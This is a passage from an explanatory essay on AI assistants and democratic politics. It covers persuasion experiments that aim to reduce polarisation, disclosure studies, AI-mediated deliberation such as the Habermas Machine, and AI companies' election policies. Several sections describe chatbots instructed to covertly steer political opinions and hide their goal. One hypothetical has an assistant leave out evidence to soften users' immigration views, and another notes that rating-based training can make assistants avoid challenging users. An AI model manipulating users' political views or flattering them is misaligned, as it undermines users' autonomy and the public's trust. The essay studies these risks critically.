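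For the voter with the tax question, the assistant could set out both parties' positions with sources, ask how much each issue matters, and show the arithmetic behind any match, as a voting advice application does. The voter could then change a weight and see whether the result changes. Naming a party this way is still formally a recommendation, but the voter can check how the assistant reached it. The evidence so far gives no reason to trust a recommendation without those steps shown, even if the user asks for one repeatedly.

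In practice, people in a hurry don't want to weigh six issues. Rand warned in the New York Times story that AI tends to mirror users' biases and describe candidates from the voter's own point of view, so an assistant that follows the voter's priorities too closely may only restate their first thoughts in better prose. It could ask about something the voter hasn't mentioned, or show the strongest point against the party that came out on top. Either would make the choice more considered, but would also steer the voter in a way they hadn't requested.

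## May an assistant nudge users' political thinking?

Raising an issue the voter hasn't mentioned, or showing them the best argument against their favourite party, is well-intentioned steering. Some researchers have gone further and built chatbots to make people's opinions more moderate or reduce their dislike of political opponents. These chatbots have had modest success in short experiments. A company that wanted to build something similar into its default answers would have to justify the goal as well as the method.

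### One conversation about immigration, four kinds of influence

Suppose a user writes that the country should admit far fewer immigrants because they compete with local people for jobs. The assistant could try *rational persuasion*. It would say that it was going to argue against this view, point to care homes and farms that can't fill their vacancies, and give its sources. Any effect on the user's view would depend on how the user judged the argument.

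An assistant could *nudge* a user by putting a button under its answer that offers the best case for more immigration, ahead of the other suggestions. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term in 2008, say a nudge forbids nothing and leaves financial incentives largely unchanged. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid", a condition that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) quote in *Nudging and Boosting*. A standard example is enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, which works because many people do nothing. The button would work similarly if many users clicked the first suggestion because it came first.

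*Manipulation* is harder to escape than a button, which the user can ignore. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, describe it as influence that covertly subverts another person's power to decide. If an assistant's owner told it to soften users' views on immigration, it might present itself as a neutral listener, agree warmly with a user's worries, and leave out a study that found lower wages in some trades. The user wouldn't know to ask for the study.

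Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's alternative to nudging is *boosting*, which trains people's skills instead of steering their behaviour. The assistant could offer to teach the user to check a claim about jobs by asking which workers it covers, over what period, and compared with what. The user could decline, or use the same questions next week on a claim made by supporters of immigration. A boost has to be transparent because it needs the user's cooperation. It should also leave a lasting skill, whereas people tend to return to their old behaviour once a nudge is removed.

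Whether an influence is hidden and whether it bypasses reasoning are separate matters. A relative who openly makes someone feel guilty about their vote hides nothing but still exploits a weakness. A chatbot can give sound arguments while concealing where it is steering the conversation. Most of the chatbots in the experiments on polarisation did this, which makes them hard to classify. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to a later article by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, adds that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. The paper concludes that researchers have to test whether a technology reduces people's autonomy and can't infer it from the word "manipulation".

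### Moving people towards the middle

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), from the German economic research centre ZEW, describes the most direct attempt to moderate people's political views. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated how far the next US administration should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded anyone who chose 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. The others could talk to GPT-4o for six minutes. One version was instructed to move them to 4 and given fact-checked arguments for that position, while the other discussed the war without trying to change their minds.

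People who talked to the first version ended up 0.39 of a step closer to 4 than people who talked to the second, or 6.5 points on a 0–100 scale. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15%. Walter asked the question again about a month later, in a survey disguised as an unrelated study, and still found an effect. But most participants never changed their answer, and very few in either group accepted the offer to contact their representative in Congress.

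The comparison may exaggerate the effect a little. Walter calls the second chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion. The midpoint, keeping support at its current level, wasn't neutral either. It was the policy of the outgoing Biden administration, so a group campaigning for it could have used the same chatbot.

In August 2025 Walter tested persuasion on immigration. Some participants talked to an AI, others talked to a person who could earn $1 by shifting their opinion, and a third group only read the list of arguments given to the AI and the human persuaders. Opinions moved towards the middle after the AI conversation and after the text, but the change after the human conversation could have been chance. The differences between the three methods were too small to rank them. The AI typically used five arguments and the humans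 three, yet participants moved less in AI conversations that contained more arguments. In the debater experiment, by contrast, groups that made more claims were more persuasive. Walter's result may have arisen because the chatbot kept arguing with people who weren't giving way.

Everyone in the immigration trial received some form of persuasion, so part of the movement might have happened without it. People who start away from the middle will, on average, drift towards it if they answer a little carelessly the second time. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, give some idea of how much people move without persuasion. They had 1,035 Americans talk to GPT-4o-mini, most of them about whichever of four issues they held their most extreme view on, such as gun regulation or the budget deficit. A control group talked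 about firefighters. Chatbots that argued against people's views moved them about 0.3 of a step closer to the middle of an 11-point scale than the control conversation did, or 3 points out of 100. The published averages imply that the control group also moved towards the middle, by roughly 0.3 of a step.

### Liking opponents more

How strong or moderate people's opinions are doesn't determine whether they respect those who disagree with them. Hruschka and Appel tested this by varying their chatbot's manner. One version argued firmly, and another made its case while acknowledging the participant's points and asking questions.

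Both versions moderated opinions equally, but only the listening version made people feel warmer towards those who disagreed with them. It raised warmth by 0.55 standard deviations compared with the firm version, a moderate difference (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). People who had talked to the firm version felt colder towards opponents than those who had talked about firefighters. An assistant that wins an argument about immigration could therefore moderate a user's opinion while making them more resentful of opponents.

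Walter also found that persuasion affected opinions and feelings differently. The Ukraine chatbot helped people understand opponents but did not make them like them more. After the immigration conversation with AI, agreement that opponents share one's moral values rose by 2.9 points out of 100. Yet participants who could share a dollar with someone on the other side gave about 20 to 25 cents on average, whichever form of persuasion they had received.

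Feelings can also change while opinions stay the same. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that spoke as a supporter of one of the two parties. Whichever party it supported, the chatbot agreed with some participants and disagreed with others. The researchers expected surprising combinations of party and opinion to have the greatest effect, because people usually assume that their own party agrees with them and the other doesn't.

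Participants who talked to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them rated that party 4.3 points warmer out of 100 than participants who talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party. They also thought the other party's supporters were 11 points closer to their own view. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them also narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties, but mainly because people liked their own party less. A researcher who measured only that gap would count both results as progress. Neither conversation changed people's own positions, and after at least four weeks most of the effects had disappeared.

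A company couldn't honestly copy this design, because an assistant is not a Republican or a Democrat. An assistant that spoke as a Republican might also give a Democrat a false idea of how many Republicans agree with them. Kim and colleagues mainly present the chatbot as a research tool. An assistant could try to surprise users in the same way by citing a good poll. For instance, it could tell a user who wants less immigration how many supporters of the other party agree.

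The participants in that study were least satisfied when the chatbot disagreed with them, and they were less satisfied with an agreeing chatbot from the other party than with one from their own. *Designed to Agree* describes a Collective Intelligence Project survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which respondents said they wanted chatbots to challenge them more. People may want to be challenged and still not enjoy it, so a company that trains its assistant on users' ratings may train it not to challenge them.

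### Does anyone reason better afterwards?

Better reasoning is the easiest goal to defend because it favours no particular opinion, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot made people more willing to say that new information might change their view. They also wrote more openly to the chatbot, using more phrases that acknowledged its arguments. But when the researchers asked them to reply to another person's opinion on a different topic, they were no more open than participants who hadn't talked to the listening chatbot.

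Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tried an exercise from school debating in which students argue for a position they reject. They asked 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view on a political issue. Most debated a chatbot that took the opposing side, and 58 wrote an essay alone. The participants did this twice, two weeks apart, on different topics.

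People who defended their own view with the chatbot showed a larger immediate fall in hostility towards the other side, by about 0.2 standard deviations, than those who argued against their own view. Classroom research had suggested the opposite. Those who argued against their own view also felt less empathy at that moment than people who had written the same kind of essay alone, possibly because the chatbot kept repeating their own opinion back to them. They did better when the chatbot treated the exchange as a shared discussion rather than a debate to win.

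Over the following two weeks, people who had argued against their own view became slightly better at taking other people's perspectives, by their own account. If that result holds up, it would be the kind of lasting gain a boost should produce. But Zhu and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, its comparison group had only ten people, and the gain was very small. People who defended their own view against the chatbot also expressed less support for democratic norms afterwards than people who defended it in an essay. The essay groups were small, so this result needs repeating too, but a company shouldn't assume that an exercise which reduces hostility is good for democratic attitudes in general.

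None of these experiments shows that people got better at judging new political claims by themselves. Walter's effect lasted a month, but it was a change in people's opinions about Ukraine.

### What is good about the middle?

In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to measuring success by whether people's views become more moderate. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale may have reconsidered, but they may also be tired of the conversation or deferring to a chatbot that sounds authoritative. The score is the same in each case, so a designer who aims for moderate views may end up "treating weakened conviction as epistemic improvement". They add that strong disagreement is often legitimate, because people can reach opposite conclusions from coherent moral views and there may be no principled position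 halfway between them.

The experiments partly address the worry about fatigue. A tired person might choose the middle option to finish a survey, but would be unlikely to do so again a month later in what looked like an unrelated study. Reading a list of arguments also shifted people's views at least as much as talking to the AI did, and reading a list involves no back-and-forth that could wear people down.

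Deference is harder to rule out. In the Ukraine trial, people trusted the persuading chatbot less than the validating one, yet changed their views more after talking to it. Hruschka and Appel found no sign that people with a better opinion of AI moderated their views more readily. In Walter's immigration trial, however, people who trusted the source more changed their views more, as did those who said they had learned something new. A person who accepts a new fact from a source they trust may be reasoning well or simply taking its word. Researchers could learn more by asking people some weeks later to explain why they changed their answers.

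The point about legitimate disagreement is the stronger half of the objection, and no experiment can settle it. The midpoint depends on who writes the scale. If the ends of the Ukraine scale had been "halve support" and "send troops", the middle would have been a different policy. Some causes that most people now accept also began far from the middle. For example, a chatbot that moderated opinions on women's suffrage in 1900 would have talked some suffragists out of demanding the vote.

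Hruschka and Appel accept part of this. They say nobody should try to depolarise a debate in which one side's position is racist, sexist or otherwise opposed to a democratic constitution, and that a minority's struggle for equal recognition may not call for depolarisation either. This is a sensible limit for researchers choosing four topics. But if an AI company applied it, it would have to decide which political conflicts to calm, and the people on the losing side of that decision would have good reason to object.

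Hohnen-Ford and colleagues propose a different goal, based on John Stuart Mill's argument that taking an opposing view seriously, even when it is wrong, helps people understand their own view better. Their prototype, CONSIDER, first helps users state a position and the values behind it. A separate model then writes a profile of someone who rejects that position, and the user argues with a chatbot that keeps to the profile. Fixing the opponent's values in advance is meant to stop the chatbot from gradually giving way to the user. At the end, the user gets an analysis of where the two sides agreed and differed, and neither side has to move closer to the other.

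The team hasn't yet tested whether this works. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and helped identify risks. Users might come to prefer it to arguing with people, adopt its summary of their values as their own, or hold their views more firmly when it challenges them. It also relies on a model's simulation of an opponent's beliefs, which may cover a narrower range of views than real opponents hold.

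### Does it help to tell people?

In all four sets of experiments on polarisation, the researchers did not tell participants beforehand what they hoped to change. An assistant could tell users its aim beforehand, which would remove the concealment that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum consider the core of manipulation but might also remove much of the effect.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI. In the week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, report how much people's support for the policy rose between the start and the end of the experiment:

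| What participants saw | Average rise in support (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone made no difference, probably because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. The researchers had also told everyone the conversation was outreach from a campaign for the policy, so participants had some reason to expect persuasion. The fuller notice added the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal. Some of the drop in influence may therefore be a reaction to the planned concealment. An assistant that announced its purpose and had no such instruction might lose less influence.

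A general warning can also make chatbots less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand told some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. The participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their view on one of 16 political topics, including housing policy. The warnings reduced the change in their views by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no clear difference. The warnings did not measurably reduce trust in AI overall.

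The two studies suggest that people need to know a chatbot may have a motive, and that they can't infer this just from knowing it is a machine. The missing half of the effect wasn't necessarily manipulation, because people who saw the chatbot's instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment argued back more and may have dismissed good points along with bad ones. When Costello and colleagues corrected conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. Perhaps a warning reduces the persuasive effect of strong factual evidence less than that of a one-sided policy argument, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

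Disclosure can also fail in ordinary use. People may stop noticing a message they see every day, and its accuracy depends on what the company chooses to report. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### How people judge a campaign that uses AI

People may object to an attempt at influence even if it doesn't change their minds. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The campaign sought either to inform or to persuade them, through either a person or a chatbot.

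On a seven-point scale, people in both countries rated persuasion about half a point less acceptable than information, and a chatbot about half a point less acceptable than a person. Persuasion felt like a much bigger threat than information to their freedom to form an opinion, while using AI added only a little to that feeling. Both also lowered their opinion of the organisation behind the campaign. But using a chatbot did not make people less willing to take part. Britons who usually avoid political conversations were more open to the chatbot than other Britons.

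These respondents were reacting to an imagined campaign, and people expect campaigns to try to influence them. Users open an assistant themselves, often for help with something unrelated to politics, and may not expect it to have a political aim. Someone who discovered that an assistant had been softening their views on immigration for months might well be angrier than these respondents.

Even if telling users that a chatbot was pushing them towards the political middle halved its effect, a widely used assistant would still influence millions of people in the direction its owner had chosen. Nobody outside the company would have agreed to that direction, even if every user had consented to the conversation.

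A nudge towards reflection is easier to defend. An assistant could tell users that it will add the strongest objection to any political opinion they express, and let them switch this off. Users who want less immigration would see the case for more, and vice versa. Walter's text results suggest that reading opposing arguments would still move some people towards the middle, but the company would have no reason to train the assistant to produce that shift. If a user read the case for more immigration, understood it and still wanted less, the assistant would have worked as intended. Outsiders could check the company's intent by asking whether it measures how far users' opinions move or whether users can state the other side's case in a way that side would recognise.

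## Can AI help citizens deliberate with one another?

A user who wants less immigration could also hear the case for more from a neighbour who believes it. An AI could help them by summarising, translating or rewording what each one says. In this kind of AI mediation, real citizens provide the opposing views, so the AI doesn't have to play an opponent or argue for anything.

### Why deliberation stays small

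Democracies already have a method for getting strangers to reason together, called a *minipublic*. Organisers choose citizens at random, usually so that the group resembles the population in age, region and income, and ask them to study and discuss an issue. In a citizens' assembly, members typically hear from experts and then write recommendations. In a deliberative poll, participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups and answer the survey again.

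Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, put the usual size of a citizens' assembly at 50 to 200 people. In a country of 50 million adults, an assembly of 150 includes about one adult in 330,000. Facilitators, venues and payments to members make much larger assemblies expensive.

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed deliberative polling, describes the underlying problem as a trilemma among democratic goals: mass participation, political equality and meaningful deliberation. Arrangements that achieve two tend to fail on the third. A referendum on the two tax plans would let everyone take part and count each vote equally, but many voters would give the question little thought. An open online forum would let anyone argue at length, but organised groups and people with free time would write most of the posts. A minipublic would give its members an equal say and time to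 think, but would leave out nearly everyone else.

Deliberation can also be slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American consultations on who should receive donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates took 20 years to agree on a formula, which many of them praised.

### How five opinions become one statement

Several of the same researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, had already built a system that might help. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who judged debates by the force of the better argument.

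A group of about five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from all the opinions. A smaller reward model then predicts how each person would rank the statements, based on what that person wrote.

The reward model learned to do this from rankings by earlier participants. For each person, it gives every statement a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely that person is to prefer one statement to the other:

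chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%.

The system then holds a simulated election. Suppose five people are discussing how to pay for childcare, with only three candidate statements. X supports a higher top rate of tax, Y supports free places for the poorest families first and says the group disagrees about the rest, and Z opposes any new tax.

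| Participants | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | X, Y, Z |
| Chloe | Y, X, Z |
| Dev and Ewa | Z, Y, X |

Only Chloe puts Y first. But Chloe, Dev and Ewa prefer Y to X, and Ana, Ben and Chloe prefer Y to Z. Y beats each rival head to head, so it wins under the Schulze method, the voting rule the system uses. If no statement beats every rival, the rule compares chains of head-to-head wins. Near-identical statements don't split the vote under this rule, which is useful when one model writes all of them.

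After people write their opinions, the system repeats the simulated election to produce a few winning statements, and the participants rank these themselves. Each person then writes a private critique of the group's top choice. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, the group ranks those, and everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another. Human mediators sometimes work similarly, meeting each party alone before proposing a settlement.

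### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 UK adults, including those whose answers trained the models. To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. These mediators received instructions and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI wrote somewhat longer statements, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, though, so the result doesn't show that the AI would beat a professional.

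Critiques improved the statements. In the three main samples, participants chose the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour a text just because they worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements were not based on the critiques. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that incorporated the critiques.

The groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues subtracted the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Scores rose by about eight percentage points on average, and in the first main sample the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. The 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without mediation did not converge in this way. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement had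 won, so the private back-and-forth may matter more than the AI.

A statement that pleases most of a group could still ignore the minority. To check this, the researchers used another model to place every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and about 36% in the revised ones. Even so, opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

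In spring 2023 the team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits for such assemblies, had selected them to represent the UK population. The participants considered nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but this increase could be due to chance.

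These shifts could have come from deliberation or from slant in the AI's statements. The researchers found no clear link between which way a group's statements leaned and which way its members moved, but the estimate was imprecise, so a small influence remains possible. The assembly was also more limited than a real citizens' assembly, because members spent about 20 minutes on each question and heard no experts. The system doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with a mistaken belief about asylum may end up with a well-written statement of that belief.

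An ordinary assistant might not do as well. In the team's tests, the Habermas Machine, which used fairly small models trained for the task, did better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro given only instructions. Today's assistants are more capable than that Gemini model, but the experiments didn't test them, so we can't assume the results apply when a voter asks one to settle a family argument about tax.

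### Agreement at what price?

Some critics doubt that a mediator should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, points out that clarifying a conflict is also a good outcome, and Mouffe would presumably agree.

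The system's designers reply that people can endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly. Statement Y in the childcare example partly does this. But the reward model predicts approval, and people may approve of a statement because it is fair or because it is too vague to object to.

The original experiments produced informative statements from groups of five. In January 2026 Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that a system seeking the approval of thousands might produce short, bland ones, which could become a serious problem. The result would also be hard to check, since nobody can easily tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes some that the model invented.

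They suggest building agreement in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which would make errors easier to find. But an unusual view that is dropped at the first stage may not be considered again. The team has not tested the idea.

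The paper lists other weaknesses. The reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would unintentionally give them less influence. Participants might exaggerate their views to pull the statement towards them. People who never meet may not develop the trust they need to carry out their agreements. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* likewise argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

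The researchers also don't know whether people would take part in good faith if a real tax depended on the outcome. They say the system should produce proposals for people to criticise and approve or reject, not binding policy.

### Changing the tone but not the opinion

In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) used AI only to suggest rewordings in conversations between people. They recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 for an online chat about gun laws and paired people who disagreed. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3. At every other turn, it held back that person's message and offered three rewordings. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third was more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it, or keep the original.

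Writers accepted two-thirds of the assistant's 2,742 suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better than people in unassisted chats did, and were 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents and let them make their case. The increase in willingness was about 6 points when the assistant intervened at least four times. The writers didn't rate the conversation better, but they also became more respectful of opponents.

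Opinions on gun laws changed no more in the assisted chats than in the others. This is a good result for a mediator, though it would have counted as failure in most of the persuasion experiments. It gives the losing side one less reason to think that someone rigged the discussion. If the assistant had made people more favourable to gun control, its maker would have influenced the debate without having to argue for anything, and opponents of gun control would have had good reason to reject whatever came out of the conversation, however pleasant it was.

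This makes the rewording assistant easier to defend than the Habermas Machine, whose participants did change their views. Those changes may have been reasonable, but the machine's makers have to show that its slant didn't cause them. Argyle and colleagues' result doesn't prove that the assistant is neutral either. They studied one issue on which many Americans have firm opinions, and a rewording tool might sway people more on a less familiar one.

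The researchers also found no lasting benefit when they contacted participants again nearly three months later. Sincerity is another concern, because a partner who reads "I can see you care a lot about this" may take it as a sign of the writer's attitude when the writer only clicked on a suggestion. But the writer did choose to send it, and people have always borrowed polite phrases.

### The case for facilitation at scale

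Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should help far more citizens deliberate than minipublics can accommodate. Their case depends largely on cost. An AI can prompt people to reflect before they post, group and summarise thousands of comments, and keep a discussion civil. Each extra participant then requires some computing power but no extra staff time, and the price of the computing needed for a given quality of work has been falling roughly tenfold a year.

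Behrendt and colleagues tested a tool that recommended other people's comments on the participation platform adhocracy+. It increased participation without making users feel less independent. Braley and colleagues found that showing people how opinion was actually distributed increased agreement between the parties. Konya and colleagues used AI to find responses that people on different sides had already supported, and turned them into policy guidelines.

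Enríquez and colleagues think it is safer for an AI to find agreement among statements people have written than to write the statements itself. Pol.is, an online platform that predates modern chatbots, takes the safer approach. Users post short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support across the groups. The Habermas Machine writes statements itself, so it is riskier by this standard, though their paper also cites it as evidence of what AI can do.

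According to the paper, the evidence shows that separate components work in carefully designed settings, not that whole systems work reliably. Some of the evidence comes from people talking to an AI rather than to one another. The paper also cites a warning from Zhu and colleagues that AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views and can change with the order in which the model reads the comments. Tessler and colleagues found the opposite in groups of five, so results from small groups may be a poor guide to large ones.

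The cost argument also leaves out participants' time. Low and colleagues point out that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Cheaper facilitation does little for people who lack the time to take part, such as parents with no free evenings.

### Summarising, aggregating and representing

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, ask whether such tools serve the purposes that make democracy worth having. They name six:

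- equality
- authorisation, or citizens' control over those who govern them
- participation
- conciliation, which includes giving losers a reason to accept defeat
- transformation of people's preferences through contact with others
- collective intelligence

They do not object in principle to an AI *summarising* what citizens say. If a government receives 50,000 comments on a tax plan, a good summary could help it listen. But models invent things, show political bias and tend to repeat the most common points while missing rare, important ones. A summary might leave out the handful of people who explain that the plan would ruin them. When researchers used models to analyse comments to a US government agency, the models changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. Civil servants make mistakes too, but different people's biases partly cancel out, while one model could repeat the same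 bias in every consultation.

Lazar and Manuali expect better testing to solve much of this. Reber proposes some questions for testers, such as whether a summary gives certain ideas or groups of citizens less space than others. Governments could also publish the comments alongside the summary, so people could look for their own.

Their objections to *aggregating* opinions are harder to answer. They doubt that politics is short of compromise proposals, and suspect that people in experiments accept the AI's proposals because little is at stake. More importantly, an election official can show the losers exactly how the votes produced the result, but nobody can do that for a statement written by a language model. The losers therefore have no clear reason to accept it.

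The Habermas Machine partly meets this objection, because it counts rankings by a published rule and lets people rank the final candidate statements. But a model still selects which statements they see. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct any errors. A simpler safeguard is to treat the resulting statement as a draft and hold an ordinary vote in which people can reject it.

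The last function is *representing* people, where a model predicts what a citizen would think and then votes or negotiates for them. Lazar and Manuali concede that politicians often represent voters badly and that a well-made agent might follow voters' wishes more closely, and they think the experiment is worth running. But a citizen who delegates politics to an agent gets no practice at it, and an agent trained on last year's opinions can't change its position in response to a neighbour's story, as the citizen might have.

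Agents like those of Low and colleagues could represent people who have no time to deliberate, but those people would miss the chance to change their own views by deliberating. An agent could partly make up for this by reporting the best objections it encountered and asking whether the citizen wanted to reconsider.

Lazar and Manuali are less worried about AI facilitators, although they suspect that people compromise mainly when they meet face to face. They would keep language models out of formal decisions but welcome them in everyday public life, for example to translate or simplify political information. Enríquez and colleagues agree on both points and differ mostly on how much online deliberation can achieve. They cite evidence that well-designed online discussions can match in-person meetings.

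### Would people turn up?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked 1,850 Germans how interested they would be in joining a deliberative session. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising contributions or detecting disruption. The researchers randomly assigned three of the tasks to an AI and three to humans.

People were less interested when an AI did the work, and they expected the discussion to be worse. Interest fell by 0.30 points on a scale where the average answer was 3.95, a small drop of about 0.15 standard deviations. But people were especially wary of AI summarising and organising arguments, which researchers consider its most promising uses. They rated AI and humans about the same for fact-checking.

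People who saw benefits in AI and few risks were about as willing to join an AI-run session as a human-run one, while sceptics were clearly less willing, a difference the average does not show. An assembly that advertised an AI mediator might therefore attract too many AI enthusiasts, even if it invited people at random. This imbalance would matter most if the subject were AI, but it would weaken any assembly's claim to represent the public.

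Participants in Tessler and colleagues' study knew that an algorithm had written the group statements and mostly preferred them to the human ones. However, they had already agreed to take part and had seen what the system could do. People deciding whether to accept an invitation are more like the German respondents, who had only a description to judge by. A human facilitator could use the AI's statements as drafts and edit them before the group sees them, as Tessler and colleagues also suggest.

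Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured interest in a hypothetical event, not attendance at a real one. Organisers could learn more by randomly sending each invitee one of two versions of the same invitation, one naming a human facilitator and the other an AI, and comparing who comes.

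## What rules do AI companies apply to political questions?

The organisers of a citizens' assembly can decide how to use AI and tell participants in advance. But someone who asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about two tax plans has no say in how it answers, because the company behind it has already set the rules.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe at length how the companies' models should behave. Separate usage policies limit what customers may do with the models. Both companies also announced plans for the 2026 elections. OpenAI's are in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, and Anthropic's are in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April. Richardson (2026), a Google vice president, described Google's plans in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, published in September.

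| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested questions | Gives the strongest arguments for each position and takes no side | Gives opposing views equal depth, engagement and rigour | Not covered in its election statement |
| Steering users | Forbids it, including by omission | Wants users to reach their own conclusions | Not covered |
| Voting information | Puts official rules and live vote counts in ChatGPT | Shows a banner linking to an outside site | Puts official data and live results in Search and Gemini |
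| Use by campaigns | Allows internal work but not mass messaging | Forbids deceptive campaigns and fake content | Forbids misleading voters about how to vote |
| Political advertising | Bans it | Not covered | Accepts it, with identity checks and disclosure |
| Published tests | Political bias | Political bias, election misuse, influence operations, use of web search | None in its election statement |

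### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's main rules on politics appear under the heading "Seek the truth together" in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). Under these rules, the assistant must never try to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering includes hiding relevant facts, selectively emphasising some viewpoints and refusing to discuss a controversial topic. On a moral question such as euthanasia, the assistant should generally describe the laws, norms and competing views without taking a stance. On factual questions it should follow the evidence, and it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. This approach resembles the epistemic criterion for facts, with a narrow exception for basic rights.

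OpenAI's instruction that the assistant divide its attention between positions in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support" is harder to apply. The two criteria can conflict, as they do for the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election, which many people accept and the evidence contradicts. OpenAI also doesn't say whether acceptance among experts or among the public should count. If most voters favoured the childcare plan, an assistant following the instruction literally would give it more space than the tax cut, but OpenAI's own bias test marks an answer down for covering one legitimate side more fully.

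Neutrality is the default, but users can ask ChatGPT for a one-sided answer, and businesses that build on OpenAI's models can set a preferred viewpoint. ChatGPT itself, however, should not let outside businesses add slants that would stop users from forming informed opinions. Neither users nor businesses can switch off the ban on manipulating the political views of particular people or groups.

Anthropic relies more on Claude's character. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares Claude to a person who has good values and is also extremely good at their job. Anthropic's April statement says the constitution asks for "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor" toward different political viewpoints. The company also adds instructions on neutrality to every conversation on its own site, Claude.ai, but people who use Claude through another company's app may not get them.

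OpenAI has revised its rules since 2025. In August 2026 it clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) from Releasebot, which collects companies' announcements. That could help with a question that assumes election fraud occurred. On 29 October, five days before the midterms, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version of the rules organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

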